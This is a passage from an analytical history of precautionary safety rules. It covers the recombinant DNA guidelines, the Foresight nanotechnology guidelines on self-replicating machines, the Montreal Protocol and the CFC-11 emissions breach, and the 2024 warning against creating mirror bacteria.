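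Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at NIH also tested one of the original fears directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into *E. coli*. They reported in 1979 that the live bacteria did not infect mice, although some forms of the recombinant DNA did when given without the bacteria. In 1977, biologists had discovered that many animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot edit out, so a random animal gene was less likely to produce a working hormone in *E. coli* than the committee had feared.

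This was good evidence for relaxing the rules on K-12, but it was much less informative about other hosts. The absence of known illness among laboratory workers was weaker evidence, partly because they had worked behind barriers. Ten thousand experiments without an accident would also be statistically compatible with a true rate of three accidents in ten thousand. Talbot (1983) still described the risks as hypothetical in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

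Biologists had adopted chi-1776 because NIH required a weakened host, so most of the demand for it disappeared when the relaxed rules let them use sturdier strains.

### Scientists writing their own rules

Critics complained that the people who wanted to do the experiments had decided how dangerous the work was. Five scientists organized the Asilomar conference, and the NIH guidelines gave each project's lead investigator the main responsibility for assessing its hazards. NIH was also regulating research that it funded.

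Fredrickson could reply that outsiders had a say before he issued the guidelines. NIH held a public meeting in February 1976 and invited specialists in law, ethics and consumer affairs. Most of the critical letters about an earlier draft had called it too lax, and the final rules were considerably stricter than those the scientists had written at Asilomar. This answers the charge that scientists controlled the outcome, but it suggests that they would have been too easy on themselves if left alone. But few outsiders could have warned of the risks in 1974, because only specialists knew what the technique could do.

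Local politicians demanded more, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk work at Harvard and MIT for several months. After a panel of residents had studied the work, the council allowed it under local rules. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that such rules enabled the biotechnology industry around Boston rather than hindering it. Companies would probably have wanted to be near Harvard and MIT anyway, but with clear local rules, they knew what they could build.

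### Weapons and ethics

The Asilomar statement mentions neither weapons nor the ethics of altering human genes. Yet the first Asilomar meeting, in 1973, had discussed the ethics of using viruses for genetic engineering, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a 2025 history. Many members of the public cared mainly about such ethical questions. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, another 2025 history, says they often saw recombinant DNA as the start of the human engineering that writers had imagined in the 1960s.

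The organizers had a practical defence for leaving out the harder subjects. In 1975 nobody could use the technique to redesign a person, and 150 people were unlikely to settle the ethics of doing so in four days. They could agree on precautions such as airlocks and weakened bacteria. The defence is reasonable for a first meeting, but it does not explain why the harder subjects had no comparable meeting soon afterwards.

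The defence on weapons was that a treaty already covered them. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after Asilomar. David Baltimore, another of the organizers, had asked the US arms control agency whether the treaty prohibited making recombinant DNA for weapons, and its lawyer answered that July that it did. But the prohibition could not stop a government that was prepared to break it. Scientists and others put biological weapons on the agenda when they met at Asilomar again in February 2025.

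### A hazard that may never have existed

If K-12 was harmless all along, the pause and the containment prevented nothing, and their success is weak evidence of how well they would work against a real danger. Francis Black of Yale warned at the 1973 meeting that safety precautions would take money and time from cancer research. The later findings about K-12 make his complaint look stronger.

Berg and his colleagues could fairly answer that nobody knew this in 1974. They had described the risk as unproven, asked for research to measure it and said the rules should change with the results, as they later did. Most of the deferred work waited only seven months, though some experiments waited much longer. This justifies the decision to pause, but it doesn't show that the containment was reliable. If the danger had been real, safety would have depended on a host that had passed laboratory tests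 but had not yet met the EK3 standard, and on thousands of people following the rules every day.

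## Molecular nanotechnology: design rules written before the machines

The biologists at Asilomar wrote rules for a technique they already had, but a small group of nanotechnologists wrote safety rules for machines that nobody could build and that some chemists thought nobody ever would. The rules covered molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of making things by joining molecules one at a time under computer control. It has little to do with the fine particles in sunscreens and coatings that companies also sell as nanotechnology.

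### Why anyone would want a machine that copies itself

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler proposed manufacturing with assemblers, programmable devices about the size of a bacterium. A single assembler placing a million atoms a second would need about 19 billion years to place the atoms in 12 grams of carbon. But if assemblers first built more assemblers, 60 doublings would turn one into more than a billion billion, and together they would do the same job in about half a second.

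The same arithmetic could make assemblers dangerous. One that could live outdoors on common materials, as bacteria do, might keep copying itself until the materials ran out. Drexler warned that such artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People called the scenario gray goo, though the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2006), considers "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment, more accurate. Writers had worried about self-copying machines since the 1910s, according to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), but Drexler was the first to discuss safeguards for molecular ones.

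### Drexler's case against a halt

Drexler at first kept quiet about assemblers because he feared where the idea might lead. The law professor Glenn Reynolds recounts in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003) that Drexler changed his mind when he realized other people could think of it too. The physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated the basic principles decades earlier.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler applied the same reasoning to whole countries. If scrupulous researchers gave up the work, less scrupulous ones would continue it, and if one country banned it, its rivals would take the lead. A worldwide ban would avoid this problem, but Drexler doubted that anyone could verify it, because the research needs only small laboratories and grows out of chemistry, biology and computing that nobody wanted to stop. He wanted cooperating democracies to develop the technology first and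 use their lead to build defences.

In the meantime, Drexler proposed that researchers experiment inside tiny sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. Everyone else would use limited assemblers, which could make only approved products. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a book chapter published online by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, explains that once a product had passed inspection it could become cheap and abundant, so people could have it without breaking any safety rules. To protect against people who broke the rules anyway, Drexler proposed "active shields", the molecular immune system that Joy later rejected as dangerous in itself.

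The plan requires the defenders to develop assemblers first and then finish the shield before anyone else catches up or steals the design.

### How fast, and how hot

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) made the first attempt to calculate how long the defenders would have, which depends partly on physics. Its simplest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in about 100 seconds. Starting from one machine, turning the carbon in all living things into replicators would take about 110 doublings, or about three hours if nothing slowed them.

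Freitas then worked out what would slow the machines down. The wind would take about 23 days to carry them around the world from a single release site, although a saboteur could release them at many sites. A design that needed much sulphur, which is scarce in living matter, might copy itself up to 41 times more slowly.

Heat is the most useful limit, because too much would burn the replicators' food and people could detect it. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules. Living things weigh about 5 trillion tonnes, so converting them all into replicators would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. Over 20 months, that would add about 5% to the heat Earth's surface gets from the sun and warm it by about 4°C. Freitas thought climate scientists would immediately notice warming of roughly that size. Faster replicators would release this heat more quickly and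 be detected sooner.

The result depends heavily on the 100-megajoule figure. Drexler had calculated that very efficient chemistry might in theory need only a thousandth as much energy, and the final doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans. Freitas knew of no design that efficient.

Freitas's least reassuring case is "gray dust", airborne replicators that build themselves from the gases in the air and run on sunlight. By his figures, they would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2.0 days, leaving about three and a half hours between the first detectable dimming and darkness. Dust monitors able to detect a hundred-millionth of the final mass would extend the warning to about 14 hours. Freitas imagined fleets of non-replicating robots cleaning the air with microscopic nets, but somebody would have to build them beforehand with nanotechnology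 as advanced as the attacker's.

That supports Drexler's view that defenders need the technology too. But Freitas also thought that replicators able to eat living matter would take long, deliberate effort to build and were very unlikely to appear by accident. He recommended a moratorium limited to building foraging replicators as hardware and, for defence, infrared satellites to detect their heat and research on countermeasures.

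### Making a replicator depend on its makers

The first safeguard is to build a machine that cannot copy itself outside a controlled setting. It might need a vacuum, a fixed temperature or power from the walls of its chamber, and would stop working if it escaped. A hostile builder could not defeat this safeguard by removing a part, because the machine has no ability to find food or fuel. The builder would have to design those abilities, which according to Freitas is the hardest part of the problem. Still, anyone who had learned to build the safe machine would already know some of what is needed to build a dangerous one.

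The second safeguard, the "vitamin architecture", makes a replicator depend on a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature, as the bacterium chi-1776 depended on diaminopimelic acid. It protects against a machine that escapes into an environment where it could otherwise work. It also limits how much a thief can build. If the ingredient makes up 1% of each machine, one stolen gram of it can produce at most 100 grams of machines, however fast they copy themselves. A hostile builder could manufacture the ingredient or redesign the machine to use something common instead. The redesign would be harder if many different parts needed the ingredient.

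The third is the broadcast architecture, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle developed. Unlike living cells, Merkle's machines would not carry a copy of their own instructions. A central computer would send each step to all of them at once. A machine that lost the signal would do nothing, so an operator could stop the whole population by switching off the transmitter. A machine without a stored blueprint can also be smaller and simpler. Encrypting the broadcast would keep outsiders from sending false instructions. But a thief who obtained the key could take control of every machine within range, and a hostile builder could make machines that obey his own transmitter or store their own instructions.

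When replicators carry their own instructions, a chance error over enough copies might also free one from its safeguards, and its descendants would inherit the change. Drexler's colleagues proposed several more protections against this and other failures.

| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | What a hostile builder could do |
|---|---|---|
| A blueprint encrypted so that any copying error scrambles it | Mutation and evolution | Store the blueprint unencrypted |
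| A built-in termination date | A lost machine that keeps running | Leave out the clock |
| Control signals routed through the whole device | A broken-off part that works by itself | Design self-sufficient parts |
| An audit trail of copies | A leak that nobody can trace | Delete the record |

These protections would work much better against accidents than against attacks. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a Foresight Institute chapter, draws the same distinction. It answers "a clear yes" to whether well-meaning people could use nanotechnology safely, but only "an apprehensive maybe" to whether anyone could keep the peace.

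### The guidelines of 2000

Twelve people, including Drexler, Merkle and Reynolds, met in Monterey, California, from 19 to 21 February 1999 to turn such ideas into rules. They were still debating whether their draft was ready for the public when Joy's essay appeared. The organizers invited Joy to a discussion that May, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The Foresight Institute published a revised version in June as the *Foresight Guidelines*.

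The guidelines' central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines also recommended the safeguards described above and discouraged evolution inside manufacturing systems. Only people who accepted the rules would have access to the means of developing the technology, but its finished products would be generally available. Insurers could offer discounts to companies that complied, and companies that refused would, where possible, lose access to patents, technology and markets. Kurzweil and More both drew on the guidelines in answering Joy.

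The drafters did not endorse a treaty, arguing that a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. They modeled their guidelines on the NIH guidelines for recombinant DNA, although the Foresight Institute, unlike NIH, could not withhold research money.

### Removing the replicator

All these rules were based on the assumption that molecular manufacturing would need replicators. In 2004 Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Drexler argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that it would not. Their paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, describes factories in which molecular tools are fixed in place, like robots on an assembly line, and pass along small parts that are joined into larger ones. One factory could make the parts for another, so production could still grow exponentially, but no single machine would contain everything needed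 to copy itself, move around or feed on natural materials. The Foresight Institute compared a tool removed from such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

This is much closer to Kletz's idea of inherent safety than the earlier safeguards, because a free-living replicator cannot escape if nobody has built one. Phoenix and Drexler also wanted to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator. Such a ban would be easier to keep than a ban on the whole field, since manufacturers would lose very little by obeying it. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented the paper as an answer to an "overactive fear" of gray goo. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a news report on the paper, noted that Drexler was the first to warn of the danger.

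Safe factories could still make dangerous products. Phoenix and Drexler thought weapons would be easier to build than runaway replicators and would attract more investment. If each factory could copy itself in a day, one factory could become 1,024 in ten days, and a government could switch them all to making weapons.

### The versions of 2004 and 2006

Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, rewrote the guidelines in 2004 as three scorecards, for professionals, companies and governments. Users scored themselves from 0 to 5 on each rule. The new version adopted the factory argument and said that manufacturing systems should not use self-replicating machines except in approved and controlled circumstances. It added advice on the more immediate problem of people inhaling nanoparticles.

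Nobody checked the scores, and adding them up was a poor way to judge safety. A company that ignored both rules against self-replicating machines but gave itself full marks for everything else would still score 30 out of 40.

The next major revision, Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), distinguished autonomous replicators, which carry all the equipment and instructions they need to copy themselves, from non-autonomous ones. Manufacturing needed no autonomous replicators, but Jacobstein thought non-autonomous ones might be useful in medicine, environmental monitoring and security. He called replicators with enough layers of protection "inherently safe", explaining that he meant safe compared with those that had none. By Kletz's strict standard, they are protected rather than inherently safe.

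Jacobstein also wrote more frankly about hostile builders, saying that a determined and sophisticated adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls, and that terrorists might, with considerable difficulty, turn a safe replicator into an autonomous one. Controlling the raw material would not help, because carbon is everywhere. He therefore returned to Drexler's idea of an immune system, but conceded Joy's point that someone might turn it against what it was meant to protect. He reported that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation had made the guidelines harder for others in the field to accept.

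### Prohibition, secrecy or regulation

Reynolds had helped to write the guidelines, so his comparison of the legal options is not neutral. He gave four reasons a ban would fail. If the law prohibited only assemblers, most of the research leading to them would remain legal, but a broader law would also cover chipmaking and much of biotechnology. Researchers could hide the work, since they used computers and microscopes that some laboratories built themselves. Officials would have to approve much harmless research in advance. Finally, even a ban that stopped 99.999% of the work would leave the rest to rogue states, which would then have a monopoly.

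The last reason conflicts with a footnote in which Reynolds described gray goo as virtually impossible to produce by accident and quite difficult to produce on purpose. If so, the few projects that escaped a ban would probably fail. One in 100,000 researchers is few people, and the open field has not produced an assembler in the forty years since Drexler's book, though little of its money went toward building one. Reynolds's first point is a better argument against a broad ban, because the forbidden work was already difficult to define.

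A second option was to keep the research secret and under military control. Reynolds recalled the American rules on atomic energy, which made some information "born classified", secret from the moment anyone thought of it. In 1953 a scientist who had left the atomic programme asked the government for a safe to store weapons calculations he had made on his own. He had no security clearance, so it was illegal for him even to have produced the results. Reynolds thought that secrecy would be even harder to maintain in nanotechnology, where experiments are cheaper and more people have the knowledge. Military machines would also get less outside testing, and officials might decide who received a cure for cancer.

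Reynolds preferred modest regulation combined with open civilian research, as with recombinant DNA. He thought professional ethics were especially valuable because colleagues notice misconduct that inspectors would miss. But he also wrote that the real problem with nanotechnology was deliberate abuse, and neither ethics nor laboratory safety rules do much about that. The recombinant DNA precedent doesn't address abuse either, because NIH wrote its guidelines to prevent accidents.

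### Smalley's objection

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, thought there was nothing to regulate because assemblers could not work. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that an assembler would have to control several atoms around the site of a reaction as well as the one it was adding. It would need a molecular finger for each atom, but the fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

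Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes in living cells assemble proteins from coded instructions without them. His machines would hold a reactive molecule on the end of a tool and press it against the right spot, while the surrounding structure kept the neighbouring atoms in place. In an exchange printed in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, where they cannot make most of the materials engineers want. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use instead. Drexler pointed to his calculations for reactions that take place without water and are guided by mechanical positioning.

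Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because ribosomes prove that machines can assemble molecules from instructions. Smalley's question about the chemistry was harder, and calculations alone could not settle it. Experimenters have since moved single atoms on prepared surfaces with microscope tips, but that is very far from a molecular factory. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing might achieve. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, later looked into the field and found no consensus on its feasibility and little explicit academic work on it.

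Even if Smalley was right about assemblers, he did not show that dangerous replicators are impossible. Bacteria copy themselves using ordinary chemistry in water.

### Rules without a machine

No company has had to choose between following the Foresight guidelines and making money, so the absence of gray goo is not evidence that the guidelines work. Accepting them has also required very little sacrifice, since nobody knows how to build what they restrict. In *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*, an early conference talk, Jacobstein himself asked whether the drafters were justified in calling self-replicating assemblers feasible.

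Rules written this early can still improve a design. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that their proposed factories could do without free-living replicators by asking what a factory has to do, not by running an experiment. If molecular manufacturing ever becomes possible, its first engineers will have a safer design to start from than the one Drexler described in 1986, and they will have it before anyone has invested in the dangerous version.

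But analysis on paper cannot show how often a safeguard would fail or how much trouble it would cause its users. Biologists learned just how inconvenient chi-1776 was only by working with it. An assembler that depended on an artificial ingredient or a broadcast signal might be just as awkward, which would give its owners a reason to ask for a version without the safeguard.

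## Ozone-destroying chemicals: a ban with substitutes

Diplomats in the 1980s had to restrict chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that were already in most of the world's refrigerators, whereas the nanotechnologists had written rules for machines that did not exist. CFCs drift unchanged up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so losing it causes more skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

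CFCs had themselves been a safer design. Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks killed people. In 1928 the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that a CFC could do the same job without being poisonous or flammable. Nobody had reason to worry about the stratosphere until 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

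### How the treaty changed incentives

The Montreal Protocol, adopted in September 1987, began with cuts rather than a ban. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20% and later by half. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person could wait ten years longer.

The members could tighten this schedule by a large majority vote, and the new dates applied to everyone without another ratification. Adding a chemical to the list required an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. In London in 1990 the members replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen two years later they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Because the schedule could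 be tightened later, governments could sign in 1987 without knowing how to eliminate CFCs entirely.

Trade rules penalized countries that stayed out of the treaty. Under *Article 4* (Ozone Secretariat), members had to ban imports of the original controlled chemicals from non-members from 1 January 1990. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and stopped buying refrigerators and air conditioners from them that contained the chemicals. Another rule, printed with the treaty in the East German law gazette Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), counted exports to non-members against the exporting country's own allowance. A country's consumption was its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 exports to non-members were no longer subtracted. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-member had consumed 100 tonnes under the treaty, not 70.

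Poorer countries also received money. The London meeting created a fund of $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, although nearly half of that is unspent money from earlier years.

### Barrett on why countries joined

A country that stays out of an ozone treaty still benefits from the ozone that other countries pay to protect, so it is tempted not to join. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing treaty, meaning one that works without a world government to enforce it. That number depends heavily on the problem, and ranges from fewer than three countries to at least 200.

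Ozone depletion was one of the easier problems for rich countries to address. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over many decades. It also estimated that the country would gain more than $1 trillion even if it acted alone. Such long-range estimates are very uncertain, but cutting CFCs would still have been worthwhile if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

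Many developing countries had less to gain from a phase-out and wanted cheap refrigeration. Trade restrictions changed their choice, as a simple model shows. Suppose that phasing out CFCs costs a country 2 units more than the benefit it gets from its own cuts, and that trade in the restricted goods with the whole world is worth 10. Treaty members trade these goods only with members, and non-members only with non-members. If members make up a share *m* of the market, a country gets 10*m* − 2 by joining and 10(1 − *m*) by staying out. Joining is better if *m* is above 60%. A grant that covers the 2 units lowers the threshold to 50%.

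Each country prefers to wait until membership reaches the threshold, after which each new member makes staying out less attractive. The drafters therefore provided that the protocol would take effect only after at least eleven countries, with two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it, so that no country had to accept the cuts before enough others had joined to make membership worthwhile.

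India's decision fits this account. India had planned to expand its production of CFCs and at first refused to join the treaty. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India signed in 1992 as its potential export market shrank and the members offered to help pay for its phase-out.

Economists disagree about whether the protocol changed anything. Some argued that governments will agree to a voluntary treaty only if it requires what they would have done anyway, and some early data on CFC emissions seemed to support them. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the protocol did make a difference. The sceptics have a point about the United States, which had good reasons to act alone. Their argument has more trouble explaining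 India, which changed its policy after the treaty altered the options it had.

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argued that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, but that trade restrictions strong enough to do so might be neither credible nor legitimate. Nearly all goods take energy to make, so a country that stopped trading with a large polluter would hurt itself. By contrast, refusing to buy CFCs did little harm to the members of the Montreal Protocol. It also protected their companies from cheaper foreign producers, which gave them a reason to carry out the threat.

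### Substitutes and the companies that made them

A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont alone made about a quarter, yet CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. The producers could also expect to sell the replacements, which cost several times as much. A government that wanted to cut production had only a few factories to regulate, and their owners could survive the loss of CFC sales and might profit from the switch.

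People still disagree about whether substitutes made the ban possible or the prospect of a ban led to the substitutes. According to the first view, diplomats succeeded because industry already had substitutes. Chemists had identified promising ones in the 1970s, and companies had replaced CFCs with cheaper hydrocarbons in most American spray cans after the United States banned that use in 1978.

DuPont largely stopped looking for CFC replacements around 1981, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed when the threat of regulation returned. In 1986 it said that substitutes for other uses could be ready in about five years if the market justified the investment. That market depended on regulation, because no refrigerator maker would pay several times more for a chemical that cooled no better. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman was still resisting calls to stop making CFCs. The company announced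 a few weeks later that it would stop, after an international panel reported that ozone had declined over much of the Northern Hemisphere as well as Antarctica.

The second view explains the timing better, although regulation worked quickly partly because chemists knew where to look for substitutes. Companies also found solutions other than new chemicals. Electronics manufacturers had used a CFC to wash circuit boards after soldering, and some changed the soldering so that the boards no longer needed washing. In Kletz's terms, this removed the hazard instead of controlling it. As with his compact distillation device, a safer option existed well before most companies wanted it, and the treaty gave them a reason to switch.

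### The CFC-11 breach

By 2010 governments were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. The amount in the air should then have fallen steadily as sunlight slowly destroyed it, even though old foam was still leaking some. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, and thought that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

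The change was hard to detect because CFC-11 survives for about fifty years and the air already held a lot of it. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year raises the concentration by about half a part per trillion, and the total was about 230 parts per trillion. Scientists needed several years of precise readings to distinguish the extra emissions from a shift in the winds that mix the atmosphere.

Distant stations could show that global emissions had risen, but locating the source required stations close enough to catch polluted air before it mixed with the rest. Instruments at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 when plumes passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol told Science News (*Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*) that stations outside Asia showed emissions consistent with a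 continued decline.

Rigby's team then used weather data to simulate how the air had travelled. For each reading, the calculation is roughly

excess CFC-11 at time *t* = *h*₁*x*₁ + *h*₂*x*₂ + … + error,

where *x*₁ is the unknown emission from one region and *h*₁, which comes from the weather model, is the effect of each tonne from that region on the instrument at time *t*. A single reading cannot distinguish a small source nearby from a large one farther away. But the wind changes, so thousands of readings give thousands of equations with different values of *h*, and the team looked for the emissions that fitted them best.

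Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The estimate had a standard deviation of 3,000 tonnes, which gives a 95% range of roughly 1,000 to 13,000 tonnes, so the increase was very probably real. Most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. It accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise in emissions. Nobody located the rest with confidence, partly because much of the world had no suitable monitoring station nearby.

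The atmospheric data could not show who was responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* reports that the campaign group went to China in 2018, just after the first study, and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by foam makers. Sellers told its investigators that the banned chemical was cheaper than the permitted one. The foam makers presumably saved more by using it than they expected to lose in penalties, given the small chance of being caught.

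Chinese authorities closed some illegal production plants (The Conversation, 2019). In February 2021 scientists reported that emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, no higher than before the breach. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. The timing suggests that exposing the breach and cracking down on it reduced emissions, although some of the illegal gas is still inside buildings and will leak out for decades.

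| Event | Year |
|---|---|
| Emissions begin to rise | about 2012–2013 |
| Scientists report the slower decline | 2018 |
| Scientists locate much of the source | 2019 |
| Emissions return to their earlier level | 2019 |
| Scientists report the fall | 2021 |

The world thus took about five years to notice and six to find much of the source. This was soon enough for a gas that does its damage slowly, but would be far too late for a self-copying machine or a pathogen.

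Enforcement was also easier than it had been with Soviet biological weapons, because the Chinese government was not defending the offenders. It had promised to end production, and small foam companies were of little strategic value. The other members never had to use trade sanctions against China, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would have dealt with a powerful government that wanted to cheat.

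The monitoring network still has gaps. Members discussed new stations again in November 2026, particularly for the Global South, but according to the Ozone Secretariat they could not agree on the arrangements for host countries. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product, and why the air contains more of it than official reports account for. They decided to encourage governments to share their measurements voluntarily.

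### Substitutes that warm the climate

The first substitutes included hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which destroy less ozone than CFCs but still contain chlorine. The treaty allowed them temporarily and later required members to phase them out too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. A kilogram of HFC-134a, the usual replacement in car air conditioners, warms the climate about 1,400 times as much over a century as a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

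The CFC it replaced was several times worse for the climate, so the switch helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. But people were buying many more air conditioners, and by 2016 HFC use was rising by 10 to 15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Without new limits, yearly HFC emissions were on course to almost triple between 2020 and 2050, to the equivalent of 4.26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

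In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, added HFCs to the protocol, although HFCs do not destroy ozone. The treaty already had a fund, a reporting system and methods for reducing production, and substitutes existed for many uses. Industrial countries agreed to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut them by 80%, and a smaller group has until 2047 to reach 85%. The agreement phases HFCs down rather than banning them, partly because medical inhalers and aircraft fire extinguishers are hard to convert.

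By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Ozone Secretariat expects the schedule to avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. The amendment will also ban trade in HFCs with non-parties, starting in 2033.

Each substitute reduced the hazard its designers were trying to avoid, but the replacements for HFCs still have drawbacks. Hydrocarbons such as isobutane work well in household refrigerators but can burn, and CFCs were attractive in 1928 because they did not. Some newer fluorinated refrigerants warm the climate very little but break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water, and scientists disagree about how much that matters.

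### The state of the ozone layer

The last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (November 2026) puts the recovery of the Antarctic hole in the 2070s.

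A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributed to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica that kept the air cold enough for ozone loss. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

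An exemption in the treaty may delay the ozone layer's recovery more than the illegal CFC-11 did. The limits do not cover ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators expected only about 0.5% to escape and the use to decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found both assumptions wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports their findings that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, that about 3.6% of the material now escapes, and that at current rates the emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. The companies are breaking no rule, so better enforcement would not help unless the treaty's members first narrowed the exemption.

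## Mirror life: a proposal not to build a kind of organism

In 2024, scientists warned about mirror life and asked people not to create it. Mirror life would be made of molecules that are mirror images of those in all known life. Nobody has built such an organism, so the scientists, unlike the diplomats who restricted CFCs, did not have to change an existing industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) draws a similar contrast with nuclear weapons, which were already in use when experts raised the alarm about them.

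### Left hands and right hands

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. Known life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and this change would require reversing every kind of molecule at once.

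Handedness matters because the molecules of living things work by fitting together. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala says, "My left glove won’t fit my right hand." An immune system recognizes bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules. It also cuts foreign proteins into pieces that help trigger antibodies, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

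A mirror bacterium would also have a serious handicap, because much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness. For example, people can taste left-handed glucose but cannot use it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. But some nutrients have no handedness, and many common bacteria can live on those alone.

### The warning of December 2024

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) set out the danger in *Science*. The 38 scientists who wrote it worked in nine countries, including China, India and the United States. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Creating mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal for some of them, and most had at first doubted that it was dangerous. A 299-page technical report by 24 authors accompanied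 the paper (Myers, *Scientists Call for Halt to Creation of Mirror Bacteria*).

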